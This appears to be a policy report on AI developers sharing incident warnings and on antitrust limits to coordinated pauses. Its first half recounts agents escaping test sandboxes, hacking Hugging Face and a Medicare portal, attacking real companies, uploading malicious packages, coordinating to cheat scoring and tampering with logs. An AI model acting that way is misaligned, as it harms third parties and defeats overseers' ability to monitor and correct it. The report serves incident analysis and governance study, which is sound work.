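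Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own network, but at first nobody connected this to the intrusion.

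On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the explanation, and they made the link on the day they compared their evidence.

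OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board. Within four hours they had worked out a way to cheat on the tasks. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. A coalition therefore also needs records that the agents can't access.

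OpenAI limited the period that the investigators examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while the web version of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI had its first warning.

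### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took much longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that when the agent couldn't get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems did not detect the breach.

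TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during the review it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. The company had taken 54 days to notice the breach, and it took another 30 to tell Australia, on 10 September. It attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

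The notice then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff read the message the next day. But the news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prompt reporting by a coalition's members would be more useful if governments named a contact who could act on the reports.

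### One contractor, four developers

Anthropic's cases involved the same contractor as those at Meta and Google. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three breaches happened in tests connected with Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped when it recognised this.

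Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, Anthropic began looking on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. With cases this rare, the three-of-five rule from the earlier example would catch about four of the six but also flag about 1,200 harmless runs. Anthropic's search was much easier because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure to look for models reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed. A shared warning is most useful when it describes the behaviour precisely enough for others to search their logs for it.

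Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the other affected developers before the end of the month. If so, the warning reached three competitors within four days. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a report by CNBC, says Meta learnt of its own case from Irregular and that Irregular credited Anthropic with flagging the problem first. All four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its agreement to share safety information, but in these accounts the warning came through Irregular, their common supplier.

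The public learned of the incidents later. OpenAI disclosed its Irregular case on 4 August, and Meta followed a day later (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Google confirmed its three breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself each time (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*). It did make sure that the three companies knew (Eastern Eye, *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). Other developers could learn from cases where one model stopped in a situation where another carried on, but Google's reasoning would keep such cases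 private.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these breaches were mainly a supplier management problem, rather than four companies losing control of four models. That explains how the models got online, but not why some of them carried on despite signs that their targets were real. Anthropic itself treats this behaviour as something to improve through training.

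The common cause also affects how a coalition should count evidence. In at least one case each at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one, and the model targeted the real company. Until late July, none of the four developers had publicly reported a breach in Irregular's tests. A coalition that counted their silence as four independent votes for "safe" would have been misled, because all four relied on the same contractor to keep the tests isolated.

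### Which incidents an earlier warning could have prevented

The answers here are inferences from the dates, since nobody can know how a developer would have responded to a warning it never received.

If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were getting online without permission, and everyone had reacted as quickly as they did in July, Anthropic would have found its first breaches around the start of June, about eight weeks sooner than it did. Irregular could have alerted its other clients within days, and the victims would have had eight more weeks to secure their systems. But the warning could have prevented only breaches that happened in June or July, if there were any. Google's happened in May, Constantin dates those of OpenAI and Meta to May as well, and Anthropic's began in April.

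Even eight weeks may be too optimistic. The July disclosure described an attack on a company that every AI developer knows. In May, OpenAI could have reported only that some agents were leaving notes on a server and getting online. OpenAI didn't see how serious this was, so other developers might not have either.

A warning in April could have prevented much more. If Anthropic had noticed its first breach at the time and told Irregular, the contractor could have closed the connection before the tests in May, and the breaches by OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models would probably not have happened. This is the clearest case in which one early detection could have protected several developers. But Anthropic detected nothing in April, so it had no warning to share. Even if it had detected the breach, a message to Irregular would have been enough, without a coalition. A coalition would have added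 more if the developers had used different contractors with the same weakness.

The attack on Hugging Face is a weaker case for pooling. If Anthropic had shared its experience earlier, OpenAI might have checked its tests for open connections. But OpenAI's agents got online by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw that agents had used in June to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Two days later the agents got out through a different one. OpenAI's own systems also gave it more direct warnings than any competitor could have.

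An agreed rule on how to respond might have done more than another warning. For example, a coalition could have required an outside review before OpenAI resumed testing after the 5 July alert. A review involving six days of work, as much as METR's team later spent on site, would have kept the tests stopped until at least 11 July. The reviewers might have understood what the message board meant, or they might have approved the restart as OpenAI did.

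Pooling could also have limited the damage after the attack. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, but OpenAI's agents remained active in OpenAI's network until 19 July, when they gained administrator control of a research cluster. A neutral intermediary with evidence from both companies might have linked the attack to OpenAI's agents before then, if Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server's name in its logs.

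A warning from another developer would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach either. OpenAI had asked that agent to find information online, so advice about sealing off test environments would not have applied. Some OpenAI staff had also seen agents get around restrictions three weeks earlier. But if OpenAI had told Australia as soon as it discovered the breach, the government could have started securing the portal 30 days sooner.

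### Evidence that developers did not have

A coalition of developers alone would have missed part of the evidence. Hugging Face had the logs that helped link the attack to OpenAI. Irregular knew which of its clients shared the same problem. PyPI, a public registry of software packages, automatically removed a malicious package that an Anthropic model had uploaded, but only after 15 real systems had run it. PyPI removed it weeks or months before anyone at Anthropic knew that a model had made it, depending on when the run took place. OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used accounts on four other online services during the Hugging Face incident, so those services may also have had useful records.

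Government institutes can also detect incidents themselves. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities and planted malicious code in a real software project. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so fixing Irregular's mistake would not have prevented this.

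Most victims, however, noticed nothing. Hugging Face noticed its breach, but the Australian government and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach did not. Victims may therefore be better at confirming a breach than at discovering it, and a coalition that waited for their complaints would have missed most of these cases.

Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack with commercial AI models, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked its requests. It had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted security teams. A coalition could arrange such access in advance, so that a victim could start investigating before anyone knew which developer's agents were involved.

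### What these cases cannot show about undisclosed ones

On 7 August, three developers had a publicly known breach in Irregular's tests. Irregular refused to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. It later said it had already told every affected developer, which includes Google, but the public didn't learn of Google's case for another six weeks. The public count of three therefore left out a case that Irregular and Google already knew about.

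ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic also disclosed a fourth hacking incident after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns. OpenAI revealed six other cases of misbehaviour by its agents in September. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These totals cover different kinds of behaviour, so their sum would not be meaningful.

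The disclosed cases can't show which developer has the safest agents. A company with nothing to disclose may have had no incidents, may not have looked, or may be keeping quiet for the reasons described in the models of withholding. After the first two disclosures, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases are weaker evidence of a pattern than their number suggests, because several had the same cause.

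The cases are also unrepresentative. All of those in the table happened during tests, where a developer or its contractor can review the transcripts. When customers run agents on their own computers, the developer may have far less to search. A victim who notices a break-in might also blame human criminals, so the break-in would never appear on a list of AI incidents.

Capture-recapture can't estimate how many incidents were missed, because each developer searched mainly its own tests and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had published. Developers could make their figures more informative by stating how many runs they searched and what they searched for, as Anthropic did. Outsiders could then at least tell a company that had checked 100,000 runs and found nothing from one that had never looked.

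## What competition law allows

Rival developers who exchange warnings, judge one another's systems or stop work together risk breaking competition law, which exists to keep rivals from agreeing not to compete. In the United States, most of a monitoring coalition's activities would probably be lawful, but an agreement to pause work may be unlawful even if the reason for it is good.

### How US courts judge agreements between rivals

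Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement. If developer A stops training a model because its own tests alarmed it, it has not made an agreement. If developer B notices and stops too, that alone doesn't prove one. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down, and a private assurance between A and B before they stopped could be enough.

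The court then applies one of two main tests. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means that the plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. The court won't consider whether it did any harm or had a good purpose. Fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in Ohio v. American Express (2018):

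1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example through higher prices or worse products.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Courts may apply the rule of reason to a restriction that would be illegal by itself if it is an *ancillary restraint*, one that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. Suppose A and B test each other's unreleased models. They might agree that neither will copy what it sees, and that neither will release its model until the other has finished testing it. Both promises could reasonably count as ancillary, because the testing would be impossible or pointless without them. A promise to slow down work on all their other models would not help the testing,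 so a court could treat it as a bare limit on output.

Safety is a weaker defence than developers might expect. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the ban and held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the case arguably prevents courts from weighing lost competition against safety.

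Developers can still argue that safety makes their products better. If shared warnings stop coding agents from deleting customers' files, the customers benefit, and a court can count that benefit under the rule of reason. It is less clear whether a court could count protection for people who never use the product, which is the main purpose of pausing work on a dangerous model.

### From shared warnings to agreed pauses

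The table lists a coalition's possible acts roughly in order of legal risk. The classifications are estimates, because no court has ruled on any of these acts by AI developers.

| What developers do | Likely treatment in US law | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each pauses on its own | Outside Section 1 | Private assurances that rivals will pause too |
| Share technical warnings | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Including prices, customers or release dates |
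| Test one another's models | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Learning a rival's plans from its unreleased models |
| Write a common safety standard | Rule of reason | Shutting out competitors, or forbidding members to do better |
| Promise the same auditor to pause when any model fails | Unsettled | Vague tests, or an auditor that the developers control |
| Agree with one another to pause | Possibly illegal *per se* | No connection to a joint project that needs the pause |

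In the first three rows, each developer still decides what to build and when to sell it. In the lower rows, developers increasingly make these decisions together, and customers lose the benefit of competition. A legally required pause doesn't belong on this scale because it involves no private agreement to limit output. Felstead concludes that complying with a required pause would not violate antitrust law.

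Even sharing warnings attracts official attention. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that his team wanted to make sure companies weren't breaking the rules on information-sharing and collaboration. He declined to comment on reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against attempts to copy their models. A neutral intermediary could reduce the antitrust risk by removing launch dates and customers' names from warnings before passing them on.

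Common standards carry more risk because rivals can use them to keep competitors out. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit opposed a proposal to allow plastic conduit in a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to give the main steel company antitrust immunity. An AI standards body would be legally safer if outsiders could take part and no group of competitors could control the vote.

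Felstead assesses the four versions of pausing in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. He sees little risk in voluntary pausing, because it involves no agreement, but considerable risk in a contract between developers, because they would be agreeing to curtail research and supply. Such a contract looks like an output restriction, which courts ordinarily condemn *per se*. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, likewise warns that a safety purpose is unlikely to protect an agreement that a court sees as a bare limit on output.

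The mutual auditor is harder to classify. Felstead thinks it could function like a coordinated limit on output, because one developer's failed test stops work at the others. He also thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. He compares the arrangement to a sports league, whose teams must agree on rules before they can sell a game.

The analogy has limits because developers already sell AI models without a joint pause. They would have to show that the product customers want, a sufficiently safe model, depends on one. They could also lose under the rule of reason. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the source of Felstead's analogy, the Supreme Court applied that test to college football's limits on televised games and still struck them down.

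The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another project and start assisting it raises a similar question. Felstead notes that OpenAI may be able to decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the other project presumably needs that company's consent. The two companies could then have an agreement to restrict output.

If A to E vote that E's agent behaved unsafely, they can publish the evidence and let each developer decide for itself what to do next. This is legally safer than a vote that obliges E to withdraw the agent, because such a vote lets E's competitors decide what E may sell. Publishing alone gives the coalition less power to stop a dangerous system, but a regulator could act on the published finding and stop the system itself.

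Expelling a member can also break the law. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member isn't automatically illegal, but it may be if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. So if a coalition's warnings became essential for selling a safe model, withholding them from F could be unlawful. Yet the models of coalition size suggest that developers join because some benefits are reserved for members.

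### Whether developers need an exemption

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei, in his September essay, suggested the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Conversations about faults and tests probably don't need a waiver. But Holland & Knight describe a proposal that extends to common limits on the computing power used in training and on the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult, and he was probably right about such limits.

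A waiver from an agency would also protect developers only partly. Agencies can interpret exemptions but can't create new ones, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, customers and state attorneys general still could. Full protection would need an act of Congress. A draft bill that Felstead describes would exempt exchanges of information or assistance about risks from frontier models. That would cover Amodei's safety conversations, but perhaps not an agreement to pause.

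The companies may want more than a narrow waiver. They have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing ...", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This position is sound if the work consists of shared warnings, joint tests and outside evaluators, but existing law doesn't assure OpenAI that it can go ahead without an exemption if the work includes an agreement about how fast to proceed.

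Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suspects that large companies want an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from new competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also treat the request for an exemption as a ruse. The steel conduit case shows that the danger is real, but this is mainly an argument against a broad exemption. It doesn't settle whether a particular agreement is legal today. To decide that, a court would look at what the companies agreed and how it affected competition.

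Two former officials say that existing law is enough, but they are answering different questions. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Under those laws, a developer can be punished for selling such a product, but they don't settle whether rival developers may agree to slow down. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "legitimate collaboration" on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. That fits the first half of the table, but a court would have to decide whether a joint pause counts as legitimate collaboration.

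Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Any company can slow down by itself, but the race models suggest that it may not do so if a rival would overtake it. The law makes no general allowance for that problem.

Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official who was overseeing antitrust in September, said that any laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A meeting gives no legal protection, but a laboratory can use it to find out what the department would object to. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey wanted clearer guidance but no exemption, a position between Woodward's offer and Amodei's request.

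### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, leaving subscribers with less for their money. They seek to represent paying users nationwide and are asking for an injunction and triple damages, which antitrust law allows.

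Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They argue that what followed shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead: Amodei said a waiver was needed, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and a day later Lehane confirmed that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

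Public statements can be evidence of an agreement, and the plaintiffs have evidence beyond the companies' similar behaviour. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and they don't need to, because their central argument is that competitors can't lawfully decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. That argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

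The case still has several weaknesses:

- The companies may have agreed on very little. Saying that the industry should slow down is different from promising to do so, and the statements quoted in the press set no speed, date or limit for any model.
- The joint work that Lehane confirmed concerned safety. If it consisted of writing standards or comparing tests, it could be lawful.
- The request for a waiver can support the opposite conclusion, since a company that asks for permission to coordinate may not have started yet.
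- Subscribers have to show that they lost something. OpenAI did pause some work, but it had a reason of its own after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and six days after the essay there had been little time for any agreement to make products worse.

The plaintiffs might avoid the last problem by dating the agreement earlier. CBS News reports that they place most of the coordination on 12 September. Tom's Hardware reports that they trace its start to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But that statement explains why no company wanted to slow down alone, which is weak evidence that they had agreed to slow down together.

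The case seems to be at an early stage. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (8 November 2026) mentions the new lawsuit but no ruling, and there was no sign of one by early December. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case may make executives more careful about what they say in public. That could push safety talks into private, where outsiders would find it harder to tell a shared warning from a pact to slow down.

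### Legal protection that already exists

A coalition that mostly shares technical warnings can rely on a 2014 joint policy statement on computer security from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical details such as the signature of an attack, not prices, output or business plans. It doesn't bind courts, though it may persuade them.

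Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help one another deal with them. The exemption would probably cover the record of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, but probably not evidence that a chatbot flatters its users. Congress originally gave the act only ten years and has to keep renewing it for the exemption to last.

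The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers more of what a coalition does but protects it less. It requires courts to judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they face only actual damages rather than triple damages. If a court found that an unlawful venture had cost ten million subscribers $5 each, the partners would owe $50 million with notification and $150 million without it.

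Felstead thinks that joint testing and shared benchmarks would probably qualify. He notes that the protection applies only to companies making or carrying out a contract, so an informal exchange between engineers may fall outside it. Pauses are a bigger problem because the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, as well as most restrictions on research that members do outside the venture. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow pauses that respond to a demonstrated risk, with a time limit and a transparent process that others can review.

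The act also protects organisations that write standards, which might help the planned Standards Authority. But it requires them to be open, to balance the interests involved and to allow appeals. A body run by three leading developers might not meet those conditions. The protection also covers only the organisation, so it would not protect the developers taking part.

Before it acts, a developer can ask the Justice Department for a *business-review letter*. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't say. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to say would leave them more exposed than before. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation". Four weeks later, the department withdrew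 a letter it had issued in 1987. Even a favourable letter only states what the department intends at the time, and it doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between rivals, and there has been no general guidance since. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. One zone covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research where at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading AI developers, who have large market shares and few close rivals. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

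The Justice Department has been active on AI since October, but no guidance had appeared by early December on what developers may agree with competitors. On 5 November the department announced a task force on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that Woodward is one of its two leaders and that the antitrust division is a member. On 3 December the task force published guidance on how prosecutors will assess companies' controls over AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance stresses continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI systems may do without approval. That could encourage developers to monitor their own systems, but it doesn't cover agreements with competitors.

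Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a wartime law that Felstead mentions, may give an agreed pause more legal protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. But the government would have to start the process and regard a slowdown as serving national defence. An administration that wants American AI to move quickly may not see a slowdown that way.

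### How carmakers' technical talks became a cartel

The European Commission has punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. On 8 July 2021, it found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had formed a cartel over diesel exhaust cleaning. The carmakers had met regularly to discuss a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides by spraying a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car use more of the liquid, and so clean its exhaust better, between refills.

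Between 2009 and 2014, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, which is how leniency is meant to work.

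This was the first time the Commission had condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price-fixing or division of customers. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation on the same technology had been lawful: standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discussing quality standards for AdBlue and jointly developing software to control the dose.

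AI developers could break competition law in the same way through a safety standard. Agreeing on a common test for agents that break out of their test environments resembles the standard refilling point, but agreeing not to test more thoroughly than the standard requires resembles the agreed tank size, because it stops members from competing to be safer. A coalition should therefore set minimum standards and leave every member free to exceed them.

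Unlike the carmakers' diesel cartel, which increased harm to outsiders, an agreed pause is meant to reduce it. But a pause also restricts technical development, so developers couldn't assume that the Commission would accept it.

### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. Exchanging sensitive information can be enough to breach it. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official, speaking about pricing algorithms in March, confirmed that the Commission can bring a case without proving a formal agreement. A coalition would therefore need to be at least as careful in Europe about what its members tell one another.

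In another respect, EU law is more flexible. It has no category that rules out every justification in advance. Any agreement can in principle qualify for an exemption if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable.
4. The agreement doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

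Developers could therefore argue that a pause was indispensable for making a dangerous model safe. The fourth condition would be hard to meet if all the leading developers stopped at once. A short pause on one kind of model would have a better chance than a general slowdown, because the companies would still compete on everything else.

The EU also exempts many joint research projects automatically. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the exemption doesn't cover agreements to limit output. As in the United States, joint safety research therefore has clearer protection than an agreement to pause, and the largest developers have the least certainty.

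The Commission may not be sympathetic to a slowdown either. The EU's top competition official has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. On that view, an agreement to compete less would be harder to justify. A waiver from the US government would not bind the Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.
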